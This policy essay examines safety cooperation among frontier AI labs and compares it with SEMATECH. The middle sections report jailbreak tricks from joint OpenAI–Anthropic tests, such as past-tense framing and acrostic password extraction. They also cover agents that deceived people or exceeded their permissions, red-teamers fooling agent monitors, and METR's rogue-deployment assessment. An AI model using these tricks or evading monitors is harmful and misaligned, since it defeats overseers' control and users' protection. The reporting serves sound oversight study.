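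Meserole gave Congress two reasons to treat copying models through distillation as a danger to the public. A student model can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, so a foreign government's hackers could use a copied model against the United States. If the copier releases the model openly, criminals anywhere can use it too. Meserole argued that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would fail unless the country also dealt with distillation.

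The argument is strongest for models that can find and exploit flaws in software, as the latest ones can. It is much weaker for the many other abilities that a competitor might want to copy. A cheap imitation that is good at customer service takes revenue from OpenAI but endangers nobody. If an American start-up copied a model and kept its safeguards, the public would face little additional danger, but the owner would lose just as much money, so the members would still have a strong reason to share data about the copying.

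The exchange probably protects both the public and the members' products, but the commercial motive would be enough to explain it. In the economic models' terms, copying is a spillover that the labs want to reduce. The episode shows that fierce rivals can work together when they all stand to lose business. We can infer little from it about whether they would cooperate on a safety measure that would lose them business.

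Under the Forum's rules, shared information must relate to a defined risk, and recipients may use it only for safety and security. If the exchange on copying falls under the 2025 agreement, members have to classify imitation as a security threat. The definition of a threat covers "unauthorized access or manipulation", which may or may not include a customer breaking the terms of service. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what firms can share under antitrust and export control law, and said it would be especially valuable on distillation.

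### Did the guidance change what members do?

In its annual report, the Forum says it played a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks. In these documents, a company typically sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes what it will do when a model reaches one. The Forum has published several briefs on the subject and a series of technical reports. From its own descriptions, much of this work appears to record what the members already did or thought.

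| Publication | Date | What it provides, by the Forum's account |
|---|---|---|
| *Foundational Security Practices* | July 2024 | A baseline of how firms currently approach the security of frontier AI |
| *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* | March 2025 | Members' early thinking on which results to publish, share with trusted experts or keep private |
| *Frontier Capability Assessments* | April 2025 | A snapshot of emerging practices in testing for dangerous capabilities |
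| *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* | May 2025 | An emerging consensus on when a model's biological capabilities may call for more tests or safeguards |

Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December, about a year before the Forum's brief on what such frameworks should contain. The Forum can't have caused those two companies to adopt the idea, but its entry criteria may have helped later members to do so.

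Describing current practice can still be useful, because a newcomer can copy a method that took others months to develop and an outsider can see when a company falls below the norm. The brief on biosafety thresholds is the most useful, because competing labs can't easily compare their precautions until they agree on what counts as dangerous. But a model that crosses the threshold "may" require further assessment or stronger safeguards, and the company that built it decides whether it does. The labs could also agree only on precautions that all of them already find manageable.

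Better evidence of influence would be a member changing a threshold, running an extra test or delaying a launch because of the Forum's advice. The annual report contains no such case. In testimony, Meserole mentioned an effort to turn the frameworks into a formal standard at INCITS, an American standards organisation for information technology. A formal standard could have more effect, because customers and governments can require firms to follow it, and some laws already use the frameworks.

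Recent disputes show how much freedom companies keep under their own policies. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* described a disagreement over whether OpenAI had followed its framework when it released a model. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that certain safeguards against misalignment applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it admitted it had no robust way to test for. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

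Google's framework is similarly open to interpretation. In it, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful" new capabilities. In February 2026, the company released an update that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, up from 31.1% for an earlier Gemini model. Model Republic pointed out that no independent body could resolve a dispute like OpenAI's before a release. The Forum has published a report on third-party assessments, but it would be poorly placed to judge such disputes itself, since Google and OpenAI both fund it and appoint directors to its board.

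### The Forum's case and its critics

Meserole argues that the Forum prepared for dangerous capabilities before they arrived. By June 2026 it had created a channel for sharing threats, allocated more than $10 million for research and developed new practices for managing risk. Meserole told Congress that the latest models' skill at cyberattacks should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would reach 87% a year later. The leading models scored about 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos then reached 93%.

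On this view, policymakers needed better information, and the quickest way to provide it is to strengthen existing channels, because new institutions would take longer to build and would have to earn trust. The point about speed is fair, but if officials were caught off guard by a trend that had been visible for years, this also counts against the Forum, which had been responsible for keeping governments informed for nearly three years.

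The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole promised not to advocate specific policies at the hearing. But he advised Congress to build on existing channels "rather than creating entirely new channels". That may be good advice, but it also favours the Forum and the companies that fund it.

When the Forum launched, critics doubted that it would have much effect. The analyst Avivah Litan welcomed the attempt to tackle problems common to all developers, but ITPro reported that the chance of success was "almost zero". Rival members do now exchange sensitive information, so that verdict looks too harsh by that measure, but it's harder to dismiss if success means making the members' models safer than they would otherwise have been.

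A contributor to an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, was more open-minded, writing that some industry groups are powerful and independent while others are a cheap way to get good publicity. The contributor suggested telling them apart by looking at a group's staff, its budget and whom it answers to. The Forum has a modest budget and depends on its members, so it would struggle to act against their wishes, though its work still has some value.

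Someone who had worked on Forum matters has also raised doubts. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information on the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. In that reporting, this person said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation, which may not solve the problem. The three companies want the new body to have more power to put standards into effect, and are discussing whether it should test models itself. All three helped found the Forum, so their plan suggests that they also see limits to what it can do.

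## What safety work have labs shared directly?

Labs have also cooperated outside the Forum. They have tested each other's models, signed a joint request to developers, let the same evaluators see their internal systems and paid into the same research fund. Most of this work has led to published results, so outsiders can judge it more easily than the Forum's confidential channel for threat warnings.

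### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) compares Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models can do this too, and OpenAI usually left the feature on.

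Both labs relaxed some safeguards outside their models that would have interfered with the tests. Access was otherwise ordinary, with OpenAI using the Claude models through the same public interface as Anthropic's customers.

Some of OpenAI's tests measured whether a model puts its developer's instructions ahead of a user's. In one, the developer gives the model a password to protect and the user tries to extract it, for instance by asking for a poem whose first letters spell it out. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly. In another case, Opus 4 recognised the attack, said it should not reveal the password, and then revealed it while explaining why the user's input didn't match.

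The jailbreak tests used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised versions. The Claude models were most vulnerable to questions put in the past tense. For example, when asked which tactics for promoting racism had been most effective in the past, they listed some and added a note about the educational value of history. OpenAI's o3 resisted this trick better, but o4-mini answered when asked how restaurant owners used to deceive health inspectors.

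On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, and their accuracy was low when they did answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. It isn't obvious which is safer, since guessing can mislead users but a model that rarely answers is of little use. OpenAI had barred the models from looking anything up, a restriction most users would not impose.

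OpenAI also tested for scheming, meaning attempts by a model to deceive or work against the people in charge of it. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on than off, although reasoning had helped on most of the other tests.

Anthropic published its results at the same time. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that the tests covered cooperation with misuse, sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong), sabotage and self-preservation. No model appeared seriously misaligned, and o3 behaved best of the four OpenAI models. The other three were more willing to help with misuse, and some of their answers included detailed instructions for making drugs.

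### What the exchange added

OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing priorities and that it had seen similar results internally. It did not name any serious fault in its models that it had learned of only from Anthropic. It most valued the unfamiliar scenarios, such as tests of whistleblowing and of "bizarre behavior", which its own researchers had not emphasised.

OpenAI probably learned more from the exchange about its tests than about its models. An automatic grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini on the jailbreak tests, but OpenAI's researchers read the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. In one case, a landlord wanted a polite excuse for turning away families and disabled people. The grader passed Sonnet 4 for refusing but failed Opus 4, which had also answered safely by listing lawful criteria for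 choosing tenants. The grader made this kind of mistake more often with Claude, so a lab that tested only its own models could easily have underestimated the problem.

Anthropic received a list of specific weaknesses to work on, including the past-tense trick. It had less reason to trust Claude's good results, because OpenAI's staff had developed some of the test conversations by looking for faults in OpenAI's own models, then replayed them word for word to Claude. Claude beat o3 on those, but it may have weaknesses that nobody at OpenAI had thought to look for. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions, and the results are better read as lists of faults than as a ranking.

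The most important limit, which Felstead noted, is that the labs tested only publicly released models. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and was already replacing its tested models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives further reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release. Much of the risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it and how staff respond to a warning. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Testing unreleased models would address part of this, but it carries legal risk as well as the commercial risk described earlier.

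OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published a second round of mutual testing. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the tests in a dispute over its terms of use, according to Briefly, which quotes the Techzine article. Mutual testing is a fragile basis for lasting oversight if one lab can cut off another over a commercial dispute.

Researchers have continued to compare models from different labs in ways that need no reciprocal agreement. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, wrote more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them. The researchers used the results to find contradictions in the written principles a company trains its models to follow. This work can help any lab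 improve its principles, but it provides no information about models still in development.

### A joint request on written reasoning

In July 2025, more than 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper on reasoning models. Its lead authors were Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. A chain of thought is the text a reasoning model writes before its answer. Current models need this text as working memory for hard problems, so a person or a second model that reads it can sometimes catch a plan to cheat or deceive.

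Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned that developers could lose this advantage without intending to. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking text and misbehave anyway. Developers could also build models that reason in internal numbers instead of words, which might be more efficient or capable but would leave no reasoning for people to read. This creates the collective action problem described earlier, because a lab that keeps its models' reasoning readable could fall behind one that does not.

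The paper recommended that developers create tests of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to deploy it. The signatories did not commit their employers to anything.

By late 2026 the labs had followed this advice in part. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies said they did not intentionally train their models' reasoning to look legible. METR found that their most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. It based this partly on information about the models' design and partly on their performance on four benchmarks with reasoning switched off.

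This is encouraging, but the word "intentionally" in the companies' statements leaves open the possibility that training affects the reasoning indirectly. OpenAI published a set of monitorability tests in December 2025, which addresses the paper's first request. The request about decisions is harder to check from outside because it depends on what a company would do if a more capable model were harder to monitor. It is also unclear how much of the restraint came from the paper, since the labs may have had no better way to build these models yet.

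### METR's assessment of four companies

Rival labs may give the same outside group access to systems they won't share with each other. In early 2026, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how each company used its own models. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR, says the work led to a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages on the whole industry.

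METR examined whether AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

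METR based this conclusion on what agents could do, whether they would try to cause harm and whether the companies would stop them. It tested abilities with benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

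The evidence on agents' motives came partly from incidents the companies had privately reported to METR. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. This finding depends on the companies' reports, and METR could not count incidents they had missed or not disclosed.

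METR tested safeguards most directly at Anthropic, where one of its researchers played a misbehaving model for three weeks. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. But the researcher planned the attacks in private notes, while an AI agent would probably have had to plan them in its written reasoning. METR judged that monitors able to read the notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. The safeguards therefore depended heavily on the readable reasoning that Korbak, Balesni and colleagues wanted to protect.

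METR has since repeated the exercise at OpenAI. In October 2026, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* also lists a second round of risk assessment, from August to October 2026, and its home page now lists Amazon among the companies it has worked with on such assessments. Assessment through METR has therefore grown, while the direct exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic has apparently stalled.

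Sharing an outside evaluator also concentrates the risk of a leak. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information. An evaluator that holds secrets from several frontier labs will be an attractive target, so the labs have good reason to limit what information it can take away.

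### Evaluators with desks inside the labs

In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team continuing access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that six METR staff had received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and publish conclusions the public can use.

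Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

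That concern is legitimate, and probably about safety as well as commercial interests. Still, METR said that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers can't tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion. They do know what is missing, because METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It had also secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

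Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR could not hold Anthropic to account. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges pointed out that an accountant with comparable personal ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objected that METR's team was too small and that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time.

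METR's record is evidence against part of this criticism. In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report and said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It found that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. METR also takes no payment from the companies for these assessments, though it accepts free access to their models. In August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments. Social ties could still soften its judgements without anyone noticing. The objection about power is stronger, because METR can criticise a decision but can't reverse it.

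OpenAI followed in November with a more limited scheme. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

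The projects vary considerably in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and the company's everyday use. It will also check whether such attempts would show up in a model's written reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests to determine how well they detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.

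NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. Both judgements seem fair. Apollo's team will see models during training, which no lab's researchers did in the 2025 exchange. But an evaluator that must agree its scope with the company beforehand may be unable to follow an unexpected lead.

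Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions it works under and their limits. If OpenAI withheld something important, readers could learn of the refusal without seeing the material. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the pilot, warned that such schemes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions. The pilot partly meets the first condition. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has agreed to let an evaluator stop a launch.

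Access is also of little use without skill, according to Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She added that evaluators need tests that others can repeat. Tests are hard to repeat when the evidence comes from one company's private systems.

### Paying for outside research together

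Labs can also support the same research without showing anyone their systems. The largest example is the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with about £15 million. Its first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian government's AI safety institute, and philanthropists such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the British government put the total at £27 million and announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI's share of the total was £5.6 million.

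Grants can reach £1 million, and Amazon contributes computing time. The projects cover alignment and ways to keep control of AI systems, which get little attention in the Forum's publications. Even if the first 60 projects used the whole £27 million, the average grant would be only £450,000. That would pay for a small academic team for a few years, but not for large experiments on frontier models.

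The Alignment Project differs from the Forum's AI Safety Fund mainly in that a government institute runs it, rather than a body the labs direct. A researcher whose work embarrasses OpenAI therefore has less reason to worry about getting another grant. But its grants don't include access to unreleased models or internal records, so the project is better suited to developing new methods than to checking what a particular company does.

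### Access, independence and bad news

| Route | Depth of access | Independence from the labs | Does bad news get published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other | Public models with some safeguards relaxed | Low: the testers are competitors | Yes, but only about models already on sale |
| Position paper on written reasoning | None | Low: many authors work for the labs | It has no findings about individual companies |
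| METR's assessment of four companies | Internal models and private information | Fairly high: no payment, but some social ties | Yes for the industry; the company reports are private |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | As above, but Anthropic can end the access | Yes, though Anthropic can remove evidence |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Agreed scope and limited time | Fairly high, but OpenAI must agree the scope | Probably, after possible redactions and delays |
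| The Alignment Project | None guaranteed | High: a government institute runs it | Probably, but it will seldom concern one company's plans |

A lab that tests a competitor's models has a reason to publish their faults, but it may be less candid because the competitor will also be publishing about it. OpenAI's account was polite throughout and praised both companies' models. METR doesn't face this problem because it has no models of its own, but it does need the companies' permission to return.

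The routes also differ in how much the labs learn from one another. OpenAI's tests gave Anthropic examples of jailbreaks that Anthropic could use immediately to improve its models. METR can't pass one company's confidential methods to another, and Anthropic made its redactions to stop competitors from learning too much. METR's work is therefore closer to an audit than to joint research, although its published accounts of weak monitoring can prompt other labs to look for similar faults. The labs have accepted METR's deeper inspection partly because it keeps what the economists call spillover low.

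## What did SEMATECH achieve, and does the comparison hold?

American chipmakers guarded their secrets closely in the 1980s, but they pooled their research more than AI labs have since. In August 1987, 14 of them founded SEMATECH (Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology), a non-profit consortium with its own factory and a budget of about $200 million a year. It stayed independent for nearly 28 years, and its members kept funding it after the government stopped. This is an encouraging precedent for a joint AI safety laboratory, but SEMATECH's purpose was to make its members more competitive.

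### A factory in Texas

The companies were losing to Japan. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that Japanese factories got 98% of their wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, through the production line, while American factories got 80% to 90% through. Japanese factories also produced wafers two to three times as fast with the same equipment. The US Defense Department worried about relying on foreign chips for its weapons, and Congress authorised it to match the companies' contributions with up to $100 million a year.

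*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes SEMATECH's membership terms. Each company paid 1% of its chip revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The maximum reduced the rate to 0.3% for a company with $5 billion in chip sales, while the minimum raised it to 2% for one with $50 million. Small chipmakers such as Cypress Semiconductor said they couldn't afford the minimum. Members kept most of their independence, since SEMATECH did not design or sell chips, put no limits on their own research, and let them leave on two years' notice.

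More than half of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff were engineers on loan from member companies, typically for two years. The companies were slow to trust one another. In the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*, William Spencer, who ran SEMATECH from 1990 to 1997, recalled an engineer whose employer had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet". In 1991, the Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* reported that members would not commit their best engineers.

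The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, reported in *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) that 14 of 19 engineers who had returned to their companies after a loan to SEMATECH called their time there valuable or very valuable. Senior technical managers at the member companies also rated the engineers on loan highly, although their own companies had chosen those engineers. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the engineers with persuading their employers to adopt SEMATECH's results, but adds that some arrived with pet projects that had little to do with SEMATECH's plans.

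Spencer advised companies to promote or reward engineers when they returned, because the best ones otherwise tended to leave for competitors. Recruitment would probably be even harder for a joint AI laboratory, because developers can least spare the researchers who best understand their frontier models.

### From process secrets to common suppliers

SEMATECH's founders planned to spend more than 80% of the budget in-house, using an experimental factory to develop better production methods for everyone. The plan soon ran into trouble. According to Moore, some members expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. SEMATECH also found that it could learn little about mass production without running a factory at full volume, and its charter barred it from selling the output of such a factory. The larger members were spending far more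 on their own production methods.

In 1989, an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. SEMATECH responded by paying those suppliers to improve their machines. Its spending on such projects rose from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years. By 1992, SEMATECH was using only about 60% of its own factory's capacity.

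Suppliers were a much easier subject for cooperation. A chipmaker's production method helps set it apart from its competitors, but they all buy etching machines from the same companies. If SEMATECH tests a new machine and the supplier fixes the faults, every member benefits without having to reveal its own designs.

Members also began to talk more freely, which a 1984 law on joint research had made legally safer. The GAO reported that many discovered they had been protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems. In a practice called blind benchmarking, each company submitted about 50 measures of its performance and saw everyone else's figures without names. According to CSIS, one company discovered that its electricity cost more than anyone else's in the group, and it negotiated a cheaper rate on the strength of those figures.

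At first, SEMATECH required suppliers to sell the improved machines only to members for a year. It dropped this rule in 1991 because the suppliers needed customers worldwide, and members kept only the right to order first. Outsiders, including Japanese chipmakers, could then buy equipment that SEMATECH's members and American taxpayers had helped pay for. The president of VLSI Research, a market research firm, warned the GAO about this kind of free-riding. A safety consortium would want its results to spread this way, but companies would then have less reason to join.

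The move towards suppliers had other drawbacks. SEMATECH invested $75 million in GCA, an American maker of the machines that print circuits onto wafers, but GCA closed anyway. T. J. Rodgers, the chief executive of Cypress, complained of "kick-back contracts", in which money for a supplier paid for joint work with a dues-paying member. SEMATECH said that 4% to 5% of its equipment money went back to members, according to the Los Angeles Times. LSI Logic and Micron Technology left SEMATECH in 1992, and Harris soon followed. All three objected that it had turned from developing advanced production methods to giving grants to equipment companies.

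In 1994, SEMATECH's board decided to decline federal money after fiscal year 1996, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). Moore put the government's total contribution at about $850 million. He said the board's decision surprised people in Washington, but Irwin and Klenow cited reports of an implicit agreement in 1987 that a successful SEMATECH would lose its subsidy after ten years. The members then contributed more than before and brought in foreign chipmakers, and in 1999 SEMATECH became International SEMATECH.

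SEMATECH declined as the industry consolidated. Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor R&D Crisis?* reports that Intel, Samsung and TSMC, three of the largest chipmakers, had all pulled out by 2015. In May of that year, a New York state university absorbed SEMATECH. One former member blamed a switch to state funding that had weakened the companies' authority. SemiWiki's *Rumor that Intel has quit Sematech confirmed by website?* suggested that the three or four remaining giants had less reason to pool resources, since each could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a project. Intel said it could reach its goals "through other organizations and methods", according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Week In Review*. It had not given up on joint research, as it still belonged to Imec, a Belgian research centre.

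Frontier AI looks more like the chip industry of 2015 than that of 1987. It has only a few leading companies, and the richest can afford almost any safety project. They would need a reason other than cost to pool the work, such as wanting results that rivals and governments will trust.

### What the evaluations found

SEMATECH met, or came close to meeting, its technical goal of showing that a company could make advanced chips using only American equipment. In 1992, the GAO found it on schedule to do so by the end of the year. Its broader official mission had been to restore America's world lead in chip manufacturing by then, which the GAO considered unrealistic for SEMATECH's budget.

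American companies later regained market share. But Irwin and Klenow pointed out that the dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had reduced Japanese competition, and memory chips had become less important compared with microprocessors. We therefore can't tell from the recovery alone how much SEMATECH contributed.

Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan asked SEMATECH's members what a sample of projects completed by April 1993 had been worth to them, and used the answers to calculate a rate of return. Flamm and Wang warned that the answers were somewhat suspect because members had never kept consistent records of these benefits. When a company would not guess at a benefit, Link, Teece and Finan counted it as zero, which probably made their estimate of the return too low. They did not try to measure gains to anyone outside SEMATECH, or changes in members' own research.

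*Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* reports that about 80% of SEMATECH's research money went to projects meant to produce something usable within one to three years. After nearly 20 years, SEMATECH was advertising a return of 540% a year, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model*. That figure is hard to reconcile with SEMATECH's trouble recruiting. Moore had earlier said that essentially no new American company had joined since its founding.

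John Horrigan looked at share prices instead. When SEMATECH announced technical progress, shares rose strongly in members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard. Shares in members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel, gained little. One explanation is that competition passed much of the benefit on to chip buyers. Horrigan also found some evidence that non-members gained, which suggests that the results spilled over to them.

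Irwin and Klenow compared research spending at six of SEMATECH's 14 members with spending at 65 other companies between 1970 and 1993, allowing for each company's age, its past spending and changes across the industry. They estimated that membership lowered this spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. The six members had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so a reduction of 1.4 points came to about $300 million a year.

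Members' average research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before SEMATECH to 11.4% afterwards. Non-members' spending rose much faster, from 7.4% to 11.3%. The $300 million is an estimate of how much more the members would have spent without SEMATECH, and it depends on how well the model adjusts for other differences between the two groups. Irwin and Klenow also polled all the past and present members. Of the five that replied, three said SEMATECH had no effect on their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

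Flamm and Wang obtained some of the data and the computer code but could not reproduce many of the published results. Irwin and Klenow mixed up their results for research relative to sales with those for research relative to assets. They also printed one estimate as a fall of 1.04 points when it should have been about 0.01. Many of the 71 companies were poor comparisons because 11 made only simple devices such as single transistors and 12 were not directly involved in making semiconductors.

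Flamm and Wang sorted the companies by what they made, added 46 more and extended the period to 1998. The table gives some of their estimates of how membership affected research spending in the long run. The standard error indicates how far an estimate is likely to be off. As a rough guide, an estimate less than twice its standard error is compatible with no effect.

| Data and method | Change, in percentage points of sales | Standard error |
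|---|---|---|
| Original period; chipmakers and chip designers; larger firms count for more | −1.9 | 0.9 |
| Extended to 1998; otherwise the same | −4.0 | 1.3 |
| Extended to 1998; also corrected for a bias in how the model treats past spending | −3.7 | 4.2 |
| Extended to 1998; only chipmakers with a broad range of products; all firms count equally | +2.3 | 1.6 |

Estimates of SEMATECH's effect on its members' research spending range from a large reduction to an increase. In the model that allowed the effect to vary over time, the reduction was largest in 1998, when research spending jumped across the industry. Flamm and Wang speculated that SEMATECH's members were already ahead by then and could spend less while others spent more to catch up.

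They concluded that membership seemed to have reduced research spending somewhat, but they had little faith in the model. In a talk published in the same volume, Flamm put the effect at about zero. The $300 million estimate is therefore uncertain, and membership may not have reduced spending at all.

### Why lower spending can be good news

Suppose 14 companies each spend $10 million testing the same machine. If a consortium does the test once and shares the results, total spending falls from $140 million to $10 million, and every company still learns the same amount. Irwin and Klenow thought this kind of saving best explained their results. They inferred that SEMATECH had not needed a subsidy, because companies have an incentive to save money this way even without one.

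Flamm and Wang thought this inference went too far. The models described earlier predict that companies with low spillovers will also do less research when they plan it together, even if they share no results. A fall in spending therefore can't be used to tell what kind of cooperation caused it.

Sharing research can even raise spending. Flamm and Wang imagined two companies that both have to complete the same preliminary work before starting their own projects. Say the preliminary work costs $60 million, and each company's own project costs $50 million and would earn $100 million. Neither company will start alone, because it would spend $110 million to earn $100 million. If they split the preliminary work, each pays $80 million and both go ahead. To judge a consortium, we need to know which work it replaced and which it made possible.

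### Where would the labs' savings go?

Irwin and Klenow counted SEMATECH dues as part of members' research spending. If they were right that this spending fell by $300 million, in-house research fell by even more, and members got the results of SEMATECH's $200 million budget in its place. How the chipmakers used the savings did not matter much, because designing new products, cutting prices and building factories all suited SEMATECH's purpose.

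In AI safety, the benefit of a consortium would depend heavily on how the labs spent the money it saved them. Suppose six labs each spend $50 million a year on similar tests for dangerous capabilities. If a consortium did the work once for $60 million, each lab would pay $10 million and together they would save $240 million. The public would get the same tests either way, but spending the savings on alignment would produce more safety research, while spending them on training more capable models would speed up the race between labs.

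SEMATECH's rules would not help here, because they left members free to set their own research budgets. A safety consortium could require each lab to maintain its in-house safety spending, or to put any savings into other safety work. The members would then have to agree on what counts as safety research. A lab could meet the requirement by relabelling product work, and outsiders would struggle to check. Economists could study the chipmakers because public companies report their total research spending, but that total would not show how much an AI lab spends on safety.

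Staff may be scarcer than money. A lab that lends five alignment researchers to a consortium has five fewer for its own work and may not replace them. The loan adds to safety research only if those researchers achieve more together than they would have separately, or if the lab hires others to do their old jobs.

Duplication is also more valuable in safety testing than in chipmaking. If a test catches a dangerous fault 80% of the time, adding an equally good, fully independent test cuts the chance of missing it from 20% to 4%. If the labs all share a single test, that chance returns to 20% and every lab misses the same faults. The benefit of a second test is smaller in practice because labs use similar methods. Still, in its exchange with Anthropic, OpenAI most valued the scenarios its own researchers had not emphasised. A consortium would probably do best to pool expensive groundwork, such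 as datasets and secure computing, and leave each lab to design some of its own tests.

### SEMATECH's dues applied to AI

The labs pay far less for the Frontier Model Forum than they would under SEMATECH's formula. A company reached SEMATECH's maximum payment of $15 million a year once its revenue hit $1.5 billion, and all six of the Forum's members have total sales far above that. Together they would pay $90 million a year, 30 times the Forum's most recent reported revenue of $3 million. If a government matched their payments, as the Defense Department did for SEMATECH, the budget would be $180 million.

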